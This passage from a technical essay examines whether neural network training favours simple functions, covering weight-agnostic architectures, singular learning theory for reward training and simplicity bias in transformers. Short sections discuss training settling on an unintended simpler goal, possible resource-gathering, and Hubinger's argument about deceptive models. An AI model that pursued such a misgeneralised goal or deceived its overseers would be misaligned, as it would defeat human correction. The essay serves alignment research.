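The search starts with networks that have no hidden units and only some of the possible connections. A random change adds a connection, inserts a unit into an existing connection, or switches a unit's activation function to another from a list of about ten, including sine, step and Gaussian. Each network then performs the task with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. In 80% of cases, the algorithm ranks networks by their average return over these values and by how few connections they have. In the other 20%, it replaces the number of connections with the return at the best single value, so that the search can keep additions that improve the return only after several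 have been made.

Gaier and Ha tested the winning networks on three tasks. In the first, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. In the second, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in the third, a car drives round a track using 16 numbers that a separate, pretrained network extracts from the image. They compared each network with a hand-designed one under four conditions:

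| Task and network | Each weight random | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Each weight trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing-up, searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swing-up, hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walker, searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker, hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car, searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car, hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

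When all connections shared one random weight, the searched networks did far better than the hand-designed ones, although their returns varied a lot on the walking and driving tasks. With the best shared weight, the searched networks balanced the pole after a few swings, walked inefficiently and drove erratically but competently, which suggests that an architecture can encode most of a solution without individually tuned weights.

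However, the searched networks failed too when each connection got its own random value, which is how the function prior is usually defined. Gaier and Ha explain that the networks depend on the weights being consistent, especially in sign. They had first searched for architectures that work with independent random weights. One attempt seemed to succeed at pole-balancing and walking tasks, until they found a bug that gave every connection the same value.

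The search also had to select for tolerance of different shared weights. When Gaier and Ha used a single fixed weight, such as 0.7, the search was faster and gave better results, but the resulting network failed completely when the weight was changed to 0.6. The networks were also small because the search penalised connections, so their size is not evidence that networks tend towards simple solutions by themselves.

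### Counting the wiring

When a network performs a task with a random weight, the learned information is in its wiring, where the search stored it. The swing-up network has 52 connections. If it has about 30 units, specifying the two ends of a connection takes about 10 bits, so the wiring takes roughly 500 bits, plus about three bits for each hidden unit's activation function. The hand-designed network has 71 weights, which take 568 bits at eight bits each. On this rough count, the two networks take about the same number of bits to describe.

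The walker provides better evidence of compression. Its searched network has 210 connections, which take about 2,500 bits to describe if the network has 64 units, while the hand-designed network's 2,804 weights take over 22,000 bits at the same precision. But nobody tried to make the hand-designed network compact, and its weights might compress a good deal.

Training can also store information outside the weight values. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) leaves each random weight at its initial value and learns which connections to keep, so the learned information is in the list of kept connections. *Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) also keeps the random weights fixed but evolves the behaviour of the individual units. Its best run on the swing-up task averaged 892 points with 396 evolved parameters.

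The coding-theorem bound requires a map with a short description, and a searched architecture may not have one. Such an architecture can produce a policy with hundreds of bits of complexity at nearly every value of its shared weight. The bound still holds if we add the length of the wiring diagram to its constant. Convolutional networks also came from years of human search, but people use the same design for many different games and images, so it can contain little information about how to play a particular game such as Frostbite.

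## Whether reward training favours simple policies

Most agents learn by gradient steps that make rewarded actions more likely, rather than by guessing or evolution. This training is harder to compare with sampling from a prior than classifier training was, because every update to an agent's weights also changes the data for later updates.

This makes it easy to mistake a lack of exploration for a preference for simplicity. Suppose pressing the left button earns 1 point and ends the episode, while pressing the right button 20 times in a row earns 10 points. An untrained agent that presses at random will press right 20 times in a row about once in a million episodes, so after 1,000 episodes it will almost certainly have learned to press left. "Always left" and "always right" are equally simple, so the agent learned to press left because of what it happened to try, not because that policy is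 simpler.

Something similar happened in the Atari game Freeway, where the player earns nothing until a chicken has crossed a busy road. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares exploration methods in this game. An agent that rarely took random actions settled on a poor policy, and one that took them often learned slowly. An agent that used posterior sampling over possible environments quickly found the best policy.

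### From rewards to a posterior

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed theory of simplicity in reward training. It extends singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

Bayesian learning requires a likelihood, which rewards don't provide. Elliott and colleagues therefore use an approach similar to planning as inference, making the probability of an episode τ proportional to e^(−g(τ)). Here g(τ) is the best achievable expected return from the episode's starting state minus the return the episode earned. The regret G(w) is the average of g(τ) over episodes generated by the policy with weights w.

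A posterior has to score every possible w, but the recorded episodes came from whatever policies were in use at the time. The remedy is importance sampling, which reweights each episode:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_{w_i}(τ_i)] g(τ_i)

Here q_w(τ) is the probability of episode τ under weights w, and w_i are the weights that produced episode τ_i. If w is twice as likely as w_i to produce an episode, that episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, so it depends only on the two policies' action probabilities. G_n(w) equals the true regret on average, but it can be very noisy because the ratios multiply over the steps of an episode. If each of 64 actions is 10% more probable under w than under w_i, the episode counts about 450 times.

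The posterior is then

p(w | D_n) ∝ exp(−n G_n(w)) φ(w)

where D_n is the record of n episodes and φ is the prior over weights.

This posterior allows for data from changing policies, but it does not reproduce the effect of exploration. In the two-button example, "always right" would never have produced any of the 1,000 recorded episodes, so every episode gets a weight of zero and the policy's estimated regret is zero, the best possible value. The posterior therefore overwhelmingly favours "always right", whereas training on the same episodes teaches the agent to press left. The posterior and training should agree more closely once the data cover everything the candidate policies might do.

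### The price of precision

A solution's posterior probability depends on how many nearby weights are almost as good. The local learning coefficient λ, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a complexity measure for neural networks, quantifies this. The volume of nearby weights whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases.

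Suppose there are two weights. If moving either one raises the regret quadratically, the region is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If only one affects the regret, the region is a strip with width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of directions in which the regret rises. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example from a toy network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units, where moving from one solution to a better one constrains three more parameters and raises λ from 7 to 8.5.

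With n episodes, the factor exp(−nG_n) mostly removes weights whose regret exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/n. The region that survives has a volume of about n^(−λ). Multiplying this by exp(−nG_n(w₀)) for a solution w₀ and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

F_n ≈ n G_n(w₀) + λ log n

The posterior concentrates where F_n is lowest. Regret counts in proportion to n, but complexity counts only in proportion to log n, so a simple policy with high regret can win while data are scarce and must lose eventually. If the better policy has a regret lower by δG and a coefficient higher by δλ, the switch comes at a sample size n* that satisfies

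n* / log n* = δλ / δG

In the experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the average coefficients in the first two phases of training were 28.42 and 126.17, a difference of 97.75. If the regret gap were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, n*/log n* would be 977.5, and the formula would switch from favouring the simpler policy to favouring the better one at n* ≈ 8,900 episodes. It would favour the simpler policy by a factor of about e^333 at 5,000 episodes, and the better one by about e^560 at 15,000. With a gap of 0.01, the switch would come at about 114,000 episodes.

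### A mouse in a grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a mouse that looks for cheese in an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. Reaching it on step T earns γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so a quicker route earns more. The network that controls the mouse has 15 convolutional layers followed by a small feedforward network. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic method that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them.

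They tried twelve combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs of each. The policy typically stayed much the same for a long time and then changed abruptly. To measure complexity, they made 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the combination whose runs most often went through three phases. The returns in the table follow from the rules of the game and are not from the paper.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean coefficient (standard deviation) | Expected return |
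|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.42 (5.65) | 0.35 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126.17 (47.04) | 0.49 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 328.69 (85.21) | 0.86 |

The coefficient λ rose sharply at each transition, as regret fell. Both depend on how well the mouse does, but Elliott and colleagues ruled out a linear relationship between them (p ≈ 0.0001), so they are not interchangeable. The coefficients are tiny compared with the network's number of weights, which is about 197,000 based on its layer sizes. If every weight mattered independently, λ would be nearly 100,000.

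The mouse always skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3 when γ = 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, and it sometimes did so when γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7.

Which policies appeared also depended on the training distribution. When the cheese is always in the corner during training (α = 0), the mouse learns to go to the corner, and it still goes there if the experimenter later puts the cheese somewhere else. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same return in training, so δG is zero and no amount of further data would cause a regret-driven switch in the posterior. When the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere (α = 1), the corner has no special value, and the corner-seeking phases do not appear.

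Elliott and colleagues connect this to AI safety. Training can produce a simpler policy than the intended one if it stops too early or if the situations that distinguish the two are too rare. For example, if the cheese lay in a random cell in only 1% of episodes, the regret gap between phases 2b and 3 would be about 0.006. The formula and the table's coefficients imply that the switch to cheese-seeking would then occur at about 420,000 episodes. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gathering resources might similarly be simpler to represent than many policies tailored to particular environments, but they did not test this.

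### Checking the formula against the runs

The experiment supports the prediction that complexity rises as regret falls. It is weaker evidence that a preference for simplicity causes the delay. A policy that reacts to the cheese's position needs more of its weights to be right than one that ignores it, so λ should rise whatever slowed the training.

The timing can help to separate these explanations. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of gradient steps before the move from phase 1 to phase 2b, which matched every run to within about 9%:

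steps ≈ −180.2 + 687.9α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 steps. Each step used episodes from 9,600 parallel copies of the grid, so the mouse had trained on about 9.5 million episodes by then. The table implies a regret gap of 0.14, for which the free-energy formula gives an n* of only about 6,100, so the posterior would have switched during the first gradient step.

Multiplying the regret in the posterior by a constant β below 1 can correct the timing. The choice of reward units already allows this kind of rescaling, since multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but reduces the n* of 8,900 in the illustration to about 630. A theory with a free constant should be judged on the order and direction of its predictions.

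The transition shifted as expected with γ but not with α. A higher γ reduces the return lost to phase 1's wasted moves, which should delay the transition. A higher α widens the regret gap between phases 1 and 2b, from about 0.12 at α = 0.4 to 0.15 at α = 0.7 when γ is 0.98. If the coefficients stay the same, this should make the transition happen earlier, but in the fitted formula it happens about 70 steps later for each 0.1 added to α.

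The formula also fails to explain why the mouse passed through phase 2b in 23 of the 25 runs with the settings in the table. Moving from phase 1 to phase 2b adds about 700 to λ for each point of return gained, while moving on to phase 3 adds only about 540. A learner that followed the free energy would therefore stay in phase 1 until about 5,000 episodes, with β = 1, and then go straight to phase 3. It would skip phase 2b at any other β too, because changing β changes both rates by the same factor.

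These failures may come from the estimated coefficients rather than from the theory. Nobody can compute λ exactly for a network of this size, so Elliott and colleagues estimated it. They added noise to the weights, using gradient steps and a pull towards the starting point to keep them nearby, and multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. An estimate of 329 means that the mice lost about 0.33 points of a possible 0.86 when their weights were disturbed. Such a large loss suggests that the weights did not stay close to the solution. A better policy also has more return to lose, so the method allows higher estimates in later phases.

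One finding does not depend on regret. In every run, the coefficient gradually fell during phase 3, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as gradient descent moving to simpler representations of the same behaviour. The total size of the weights kept rising, so shrinking weights cannot explain the fall. But larger weights can make a network more certain of its choices and therefore less sensitive to noise, which might lower the estimated coefficient without any other simplification.

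### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting state. Environments without randomness satisfy this if the network can express an optimal policy, but random rewards can violate it. For example, if the best policy is to take a bet that gives 2 or 0 points with equal probability, the best expected return is 1, but every winning episode earns 2. A text generator whose environment only appends tokens doesn't face this randomness, but one that searches a changing website may.

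This condition is enough for optimal policies. Phases 1 and 2b are not optimal, so for them the result also needs a condition on how much the cost estimates vary. Elliott and colleagues say that one must check this second condition case by case, and they do not report checking it for the gridworld.

Strictly speaking, the theorem also doesn't cover the network in the experiment. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, but the network uses ReLUs, which are not smooth at zero. It also assumes that some setting of the weights gives an optimal policy, but a network that turns finite scores into probabilities always has some chance of making a wrong move. These mismatches may not matter in practice.

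I think there is a more serious gap in the treatment of self-generated data. Ordinary singular learning theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, a limitation that *From SLT to AIT* also tries to overcome. Elliott and colleagues allow each episode to come from a different policy, but they take the sequence of policies as given and the episodes as independent. In real training, a lucky episode changes the next policy and therefore the next episode, and this feedback allowed the two-button agent to get stuck.

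The formula is also exact only in the limit of unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data, the formula's errors can be very large in high-dimensional networks, possibly growing exponentially with the number of parameters.

### Precise weights and long programs

The learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights must be set, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two using the Solomonoff distribution M. This gives a string the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, will produce output beginning with that string. Strings with short programs therefore have high probability. For n independent observations X^n from a fixed source, they prove that

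−log M(X^n) ≤ n L_n(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms

where L_n(w₀) is the average loss of the model's best weights on those observations. A model that fits well with a low λ thus guarantees that the data have a fairly short description, after a fixed cost for describing the model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) similarly derives a code for neural networks whose excess length depends on the local learning coefficient, and *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) sketches a link between λ and the size of a Turing machine.

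Troiani and Murfet's bound holds in only one direction. Data with a very short description can still have a high λ in a particular network, because λ depends on the network's architecture. For example, an architecture could have a built-in table of 128 arbitrary button presses that the agent follows when a single weight has the right value. That policy would have a λ of about 1/2 and a long description. If "always left" needed 50 separately tuned weights in the same architecture, it would have a λ of about 25, even though its description is one line.

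Joar Skalse makes this objection in *My criticism of singular learning theory*, using a model of polynomials. A commenter agrees that λ and program length differ, describing λ as how much it takes to refine weights that are almost right, which is relative to the network, whereas program length is absolute. Skalse calls his own example pathological and thinks that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he argues that the mathematics does not prove this, so any claim about which functions a network tends to learn needs separate evidence about that network.

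The learning coefficient, λ, also doesn't explain the classifier result that started the argument. In the seven-bit experiment, a small enough change to typical weights leaves all 128 answers the same, so every function the network typically produces fills a region of positive volume in weight space. If only wrong answers count as error, λ is zero for all of these functions, and the enormous differences in P(f) are in the constant terms that the free-energy formula drops. By contrast, each exact stochastic policy normally has a prior probability of zero, but λ can still rank these policies by how fast the volume around them shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

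The posterior over weights also differs from the function prior in that it can give very different probabilities to two mechanisms that always produce the same output. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that two algorithms for the same function can have different local geometries. The falling coefficient in phase 3 may be an example in a trained agent. So training could in principle favour one goal over another even if both led to the same behaviour. But λ would favour the goal that tolerates more error in the weights, which need not be the one with the shortest description.

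### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a comparison for reward training like the one Mingard and colleagues made between SGD and Bayesian probabilities. Elliott and colleagues compare the phases of training with the theory's qualitative predictions and list the exact relation between the posterior and gradient training as an open problem.

*Stochastic Particle-Optimization Sampling and the Non-Asymptotic Convergence Theory* (2018) describes the most closely related training method. It treats the best policy as a distribution over weights proportional to exp(J(θ)/α)p(θ), where J is the expected return, p is the prior and α is now a temperature. This has the same form as the posterior of Elliott and colleagues. The experiments sampled from it with 16 small networks at a time to improve exploration, so they do not show whether ordinary training finds policies in the same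 proportions. Most other work on "posterior sampling", including *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), is about sampling environments rather than policy weights.

Each training run also gathers its own episodes and so defines its own posterior, which complicates a direct comparison. In a small task, one could avoid this problem by calculating the exact regret of many randomly drawn networks, weighting each draw by exp(−nβG(w)), and comparing the resulting policy frequencies with those from thousands of training runs. Repeating the runs with more exploration would then show how much of any mismatch comes from limited exploration.

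## Simplicity bias in untrained and pretrained language models

Many agents start as language models, which learn to predict text before they are trained on reward. The classifier argument can apply to these agents only if it also holds for transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which mix information from different positions in the text, and small MLPs, which process each position separately.

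### Random transformers as classifiers

The closest counterpart to the seven-bit experiment uses transformers that read a string of bits and give a yes-or-no answer. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared them with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. Their main measure of complexity was sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the answer:

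S(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)]

A constant function has a sensitivity of 0. For 20-bit inputs, a function that copies one of the bits has a sensitivity of 1/20, and a function chosen at random has a sensitivity of about 1/2. Parity has the maximum sensitivity of 1, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of 1s is odd. A very short program can compute parity, so a bias toward low sensitivity is also a bias against some simple functions.

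Bhattamishra and colleagues sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, or from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity and LSTMs had clearly higher sensitivity. With Xavier initialisation, which is much closer to normal practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The large gap between the architectures therefore depends on initial weights much larger than usual.

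Sensitivity can also be low merely because a network gives the same answer to almost every input. Suppose a network answers "yes" to 99% of all 20-bit strings, and its "no" answers are scattered at random. Flipping one input bit changes the answer only about 2% of the time, but listing the exceptions takes about 85,000 bits. Dividing the sensitivity by 2p(1−p), where p is the share of "yes" answers, corrects for this. The result is 1 for the network with scattered exceptions and 0.1 for the function that copies one bit.

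The training experiments are harder to explain in this way. Bhattamishra and colleagues first gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both architectures until they made no mistakes. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers. There are about 10^12 strings of 40 bits, so these values almost entirely measure how the networks label strings outside the training data.

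A transformer could still get a low value by memorising the 1,000 labels and giving one answer everywhere else. It could not learn a balanced rule that way. The next experiment used rules that depend on only a few bits, such as the parity of four fixed bits out of 40. Even with 10% of the training labels wrong, transformers classified new strings almost perfectly, whereas LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly. But earlier studies found that LSTMs do better than transformers on parity over all the bits. Transformers seem to favour rules that ignore most of the input, which is a narrower preference than one for short programs.

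### Strings from random networks

A text generator has too many possible contexts for researchers to list its answer to each, so they score the strings it writes instead. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They drew new random weights for each string and considered strings made of only two tokens, written here as 0 and 1. They defined a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000… has a complexity of 1 and 0101… has 2.

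Among a million strings of ten tokens, less complex strings were exponentially more common. Goldblum and colleagues then generated 100,000 strings of 100 tokens from each model and from a uniform distribution to test whether the models' strings were simpler on average. The uniformly random strings had a mean complexity of 98.36.

| GPT-2 size | Mean complexity, random weights | Mean complexity, pretrained |
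|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The test rejects the hypothesis that random networks generate strings at least as complex as uniformly random ones (t ≈ −40). But the difference is only 0.36 out of 98, or less than 0.4%, and it is statistically significant because the sample is so large.

The difference is also hard to interpret because this measure detects only one type of pattern, a repeating block. The shortest repeating block of a 100-token string has length 100 − m, where m is the length of the longest stretch, shorter than the whole string, that appears at both its beginning and its end. A string of fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s therefore has the maximum complexity of 100, although a very short program can print it. On average, m is 1.64 tokens in uniformly random strings and 2.00 tokens in strings from random GPT-2 networks.

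A fixed bias toward one token could alone produce this difference. If each network produced one of its two tokens about two-thirds of the time, regardless of context, the average match would be about 2 tokens. The 100-token result is therefore not evidence that random transformers are biased toward any other pattern.

The pretrained models differ far more from the baseline, but the average may not describe a typical output. An average of 46 would result if just over half the strings repeated a single token and the rest were random. The strings also come from weights trained on text, so they don't measure the function prior.

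SimBa took its frequency score for untrained networks from *Neural Redshift*, in which Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) also examined which components of GPT-2 affect the complexity of the strings it generates. They drew random weights, gave the network one random token, and generated 100 tokens by greedy decoding. They averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such strings for each version of the architecture and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, so only comparisons between versions are meaningful.

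With its default MLP activation function, GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU), GPT-2 produced relatively simple strings. Replacing GELU with ReLU made the strings simpler, while tanh or a sine function made them more complex. With a Gaussian function, complexity started low but rose above that of most other functions as the activations grew. Increasing the scale of the activations in layer normalisation generally raised complexity, and adding layers magnified these differences.

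The evidence about attention is indirect. In plain MLPs, Teney and colleagues found that multiplying activations together raised complexity, while residual connections and layer normalisation lowered it. They infer that attention raises complexity in transformers, because it also multiplies activations, and that the other two components lower it.

### Favourite tokens

Randomly initialised transformers predict some tokens more often than others. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained networks 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the most likely next token for each. If the predictions were spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would come up 0.002% of the time.

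A small GPT-2-style network with random weights chose its most common token for 2.6% to 6.75% of inputs, depending on the random seed and the length of the input. A version with 1.2 billion weights did so for 3.95% to 10.2%. The most common token differed from seed to seed. Even at the highest of these rates, the network chose other tokens for about 90% of inputs, so random transformers do not pick the same token for every input. In a small network modelled on Meta's LLaMA-2, the most common token came up only 6 to 9 times in 10,000, compared with the roughly 4 times typically expected for the most common token by chance.

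Li and colleagues trace the effect to the MLPs' activation functions. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so its output vectors for two unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. In a simplified network, the cosine similarity between these vectors is 1/π (about 0.32) after one ReLU layer and grows with each further layer. With tanh, which treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, it stays at zero. Attention then strengthens the effect by averaging over positions, which cancels much of what differs between inputs and keeps what they share.

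In the full network, the final vectors for different inputs had an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and almost zero without MLPs. The network scores each token by how well that token's vector lines up with the final vector, so a shared direction gives the same few tokens higher scores on every input.

This mechanism could explain part of the ranking that Teney and colleagues found, in which ReLU gave the simplest strings and the symmetric functions, tanh and sine, gave more complex ones. Greedy decoding would amplify the effect. In the extreme case where the next token depends only on the current one, a string starts to loop as soon as any token repeats. A token chosen for 5% of inputs would appear a second time after about 40 steps on average, whereas 100 uniform choices from GPT-2's vocabulary would contain a repeat only about 10% of the time.

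The mechanism does not explain everything. Teney and colleagues found that a larger scale in layer normalisation produces more complex strings. One might expect simpler strings, because Li and colleagues found that layer normalisation strengthens the shared direction by spreading the inputs to GELU over a wider range.

Li and colleagues also found that training does not completely erase a network's initial bias. After they trained a network on web text, its hidden activations were still weakly correlated with its activations before training, and they could use such correlations to tell which seed a trained model had started from. This is evidence that the initial weights leave a lasting trace, but it does not show that trained models still favour the same tokens in their output.

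### Can the strings show a preference for short programs?

Repetition and a preference for one token both lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, so a low score doesn't show that a network favours short programs in general. An untrained language model can favour patterns of repetition, but it provably can't favour counting. Standard initialisation draws every token's vector independently from the same distribution, so swapping the labels of any two tokens leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The string "1, 2, 3, …, 100" is therefore exactly as probable as any other string of 100 different tokens, as long as the prompt contains none of them.

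A random network could still favour repetitive patterns that short programs can generate over equally repetitive patterns that they can't. The ten-token experiment is large enough to check this, since a million draws average about 1,000 for each of the 1,024 possible strings. If the network's only bias were towards one token, all 252 strings with five 0s and five 1s would be equally common. A clear excess of 0101010101 among them would rule out that bias as the full explanation.

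The excess might still come from a tendency to switch after each token. Comparing 0011001100 with the 29 other strings that start with 0, contain six 0s and switch four times would also control for that. A network whose choice depends only on the previous token makes all 30 equally likely, even if the strength of its preferences varies from seed to seed. Goldblum and colleagues instead group their strings by complexity, which mixes these effects.

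A simple control for the strings of Teney and colleagues would be to shuffle each string's tokens and score it again. Shuffling doesn't change a string that repeats a single token, so such a string would count only as evidence that the model tends to output that token. Using ordinary sampling instead of greedy decoding would show how much of the repetition comes from the decoding rule.

One experiment by Goldblum and colleagues largely avoids the problem, but it uses trained models. They wrote short formulas for number sequences using addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ..., which does not repeat. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for a formula that generates it.

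They then measured the probability that GPT-3, a later OpenAI model, gave to the first 30 digits of each sequence. On average, this probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences a higher probability than smaller versions did. A bias towards one token can't explain this. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, which contains many simple number sequences. By the labelling argument, an untrained model could not have had this preference for arithmetic, so GPT-3 must have acquired it in training.

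### What a network learns first

Another type of evidence comes from what a transformer learns first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, classify the patterns in a text by how many tokens they involve at once. A model that knows which words tend to occur together has learned interactions between pairs, but other patterns appear only when many words are considered together.

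To separate these orders of interaction, Rende and colleagues built simplified transformers that can represent interactions among only a limited number of tokens. With n layers, the limit is 2^(n−1) + 1, so two, four and six layers capture interactions among up to 3, 9 and 33 tokens. They trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and used them to rewrite test-set stories into what they call clones. Each clone keeps patterns up to the chosen order and loses the rest. The clone limited to three-token interactions contains phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

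Rende and colleagues then trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories to fill in missing words, and tested it on the clones as it learned. Its error on the three-token clone hardly changed after about 10,000 steps, and its error on the nine-token clone levelled off after about 30,000. Its error on the 33-token clone was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small model that predicts the next token also levelled off first on the low-order clones, within about 500 steps. Rende and colleagues caution that their method of sampling the clones may have left some unwanted correlations in them.

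This shows that transformers learn low-order patterns first, but an order of learning is not a prior. For example, when gradient descent fits a straight line, it normally reaches the same line from any initial weights, because squared error has a single minimum. The prior therefore has no effect on the result, yet training may get the slope right long before the intercept. The brute-force sampler from the classifier argument has no order of learning, but the prior determines its result.

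Rende and colleagues analyse a two-layer model that shows the difference clearly. Its weights start at or very near zero, so there is practically only one initial function, rather than a range in which a prior could favour some over others. The last layer still learns first because it connects directly to the input, while the first layer's gradient is proportional to the last layer's weights and so starts close to zero. The order of learning also depends on the data, since common word pairs can reduce the error quickly and therefore produce large gradients early.

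The order can still affect the final model if training stops before the model learns the complicated patterns. But this is a preference for simple functions that fit the data less well, whereas the classifier argument is about which function training produces among those that fit equally well.

### Fewest rules or fewest layers

When two programs fit the training data equally well, a transformer does not always learn the one that looks simpler. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) developed a programming language whose programs can be compiled into transformer weights, which let them compare trained networks with known programs. In one test, they trained transformers to compute parity on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits.

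Their sequential program moves along the string one position per layer and flips its answer at each 1. It needs only 7 rules, but it needs more layers for longer strings. The other program counts all the 1s in a single layer and then looks up whether the count is odd. It needs separate rules for different counts, so it had 31 rules after Shaw and colleagues removed everything the training strings did not require. It works on longer strings, but only if they contain no more 1s than the training strings did.

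The trained transformers failed in the same way. They handled some longer strings but not strings with more 1s than they had seen in training, even when they had enough layers to run the sequential program. Shaw and colleagues conclude that training in this setting does not favour the program with the fewest rules, and that the program with the fewest layers better matches the networks' behaviour. They report a similar result on SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Their program for SCAN needs up to 512 layers, and trained networks with up to 256 layers in each of their two halves generalised poorly.

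This is evidence against only one measure of simplicity. The counts of 7 and 31 depend on the programming language, as Kolmogorov complexity does. In a language with a built-in command for the remainder after division by 2, "count the 1s and take the remainder" would be very short. But the networks didn't learn that rule either, since it would also work for strings with more 1s, and what they learned did not.

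The result also doesn't show whether the prior or the training process is responsible. The sequential program might be common among random networks but hard for gradient descent to find, because the error signal must pass through many layers. Shaw and colleagues instead trained the MLPs to reproduce each step of the version that uses relative positions, and compiled the other weights. These networks generalised to all the tested lengths, so a transformer can represent the program and learn its individual steps.

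This distinction matters for Hubinger's argument about deceptive models, which is based on the length of the program a model implements. If training favours programs that need few consecutive steps, a goal with a short description has no advantage when acting on it takes a long chain of reasoning.

### How much weight space a trained model occupies

One can also try to measure the prior probability of a trained language model more directly. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region of weight space around a trained network in which networks behave similarly to it. They measure volume under a Gaussian or uniform distribution, so the volume is the probability that random weights would land in the region. A probability of 2^(−B) corresponds to an information content of B bits.

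Unlike the local learning coefficient, local volume gives the actual size of the region for a given allowed difference, including the constant terms that the free-energy formula drops. It is therefore closer to the original classifier argument.

The region's volume is difficult to estimate because the region is very narrow in some directions and wide in others. Scherlis and Belrose adapted an existing method that is very fast but often gives only a lower bound on the volume. Underestimating the volume makes the network look more complex than it is. They improved the bound with importance sampling, using gradient information that common optimisers already collect.

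Local volume also leaves out distant regions that compute the same function. The base version of GPT-2 has 12 MLPs with 3,072 hidden units each, and reordering the units within each MLP gives about 2^374,000 equivalent copies of any typical set of weights. The function's total probability is therefore at least that many times the local volume. This factor cancels in comparisons between networks with the same architecture, so local volume is more useful for comparing networks than as an absolute probability.

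Scherlis and Belrose found that information content rises as a language model trains, as one would expect of a measure of complexity. They say their results are consistent with the "volume hypothesis", which holds that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions occupy more weight space and the optimiser is sensitive to volume among low-loss weights.

The rise during training is weak evidence for the second half of that hypothesis. A network that predicts text better has to get more details right, so its region should shrink even if volume had no effect on which solution the optimiser found. A stronger test would train many small language models on the same text to the same loss, estimate their volumes, and check whether training finds solutions with larger volumes proportionally more often. This would compare separate solutions that training could have reached, unlike experiments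 that perturb pretrained weights.

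## Good solutions near the weights of a pretrained language model

Fine-tuning a language model starts from the weights of a base model, θ₀, which pretraining has already moved far from their random initial values. The initialisation distribution therefore no longer describes which functions are near the current weights. A more relevant distribution is centred on θ₀ and can be sampled by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. This distribution has its own function prior, and the brute-force sampling argument from the classifier experiments applies to it unchanged, with the fine-tuning data as the training set.

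### How many neighbours do better

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often a draw from this cloud beats the base model. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m]

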